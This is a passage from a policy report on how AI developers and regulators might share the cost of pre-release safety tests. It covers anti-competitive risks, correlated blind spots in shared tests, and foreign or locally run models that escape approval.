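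Leaders might also use the rules to keep followers out. They could refuse to share their tests, or propose tests that their own models pass easily but that are expensive for others. Giving followers a right to use the tests if they pay would stop leaders from blocking them by refusing to share. To prevent leaders from proposing tests that favor their own models, a regulator would need to choose the tests itself and accept equivalent ones. If prices depended on market share, developers could report their sales to the regulator, which would calculate the bills without showing competitors the figures.

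A bipartisan bill announced in July (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) would let AI developers share information about security threats, with safeguards against anti-competitive behavior. A law on shared tests would need similar safeguards.

Requiring approval can itself protect established companies. Londoño warns that a government with power over AI releases may come under the industry's influence or punish companies it dislikes. Londoño opposes FDA-style approval for AI but credits the FDA with having an established process and making decisions on technical grounds. A payment rule would give companies another decision to lobby over, so the law should set the payment formula instead of leaving each price to officials.

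### Shared blind spots

As with shared chemical data, a mistake in a shared AI test affects every company that uses it. Suppose four models have the same dangerous ability, and any one test has a 10% chance of missing it. The outcomes depend on how the developers organize their testing.

| Arrangement | Cost of building the tests | Chance that all four models pass | Chance that at least one passes |
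|---|---|---|---|
| One shared test | $20 million | 10% | 10% |
| A separate test for each model | $80 million | 0.01% | 34% |
| Two shared tests, both run on every model | $40 million | 1% | 1% |

If four developers test separately, it is very unlikely that all of them will miss the danger. But any one of them could miss it and release a dangerous model, and one such model may be enough to cause a disaster. Separate tests would work much better if a developer that found the danger had to warn the others, because the danger would then go unnoticed only if all four tests missed it.

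Two shared tests do better on this measure than one, and cost half as much as four separate ones. This calculation is valid only if the tests fail independently, so different teams would have to build them using different methods. A levy could fund both teams directly. Under a payment rule, the regulator could require evidence from two unrelated sources and let developers share the cost of both.

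Another risk of sharing safeguards is that different developers' AI systems, if trained in the same way, may develop the same flaws. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a higher correlation between risks generally makes a race to release more likely. Sharing tests does not directly create shared flaws, but systems trained to pass the same tests could end up with similar weaknesses.

### Developers that never apply

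A foreign developer can publish a model's weights without asking an American or European regulator. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, might never apply for approval or pay for anyone's tests. Followers subject to the rule would then bear a cost that a foreign rival avoids. A $1 million charge would hardly matter to most of them, but a $30 million charge might persuade some to release their models from another country.

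A government could require AI models to be approved before they enter its market. It could bar cloud companies from hosting an unapproved model for local customers, and bar businesses from building one into products sold there. The cloud company would then resemble an importer under REACH, which has to register a chemical that a foreign company made. The cloud company would pay for the reusable tests and run them on the model.

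Such hosts could rely on a single set of test results unusually easily, because they would all be running identical weights. They could split the cost of those results, as chemical companies do, and each host would need further tests only for its own filters and tools.

Neither these conditions nor any rule on sharing the cost of tests would affect people who download a model and run it on their own machines. Some of these people are among the users a regulator has most reason to worry about.
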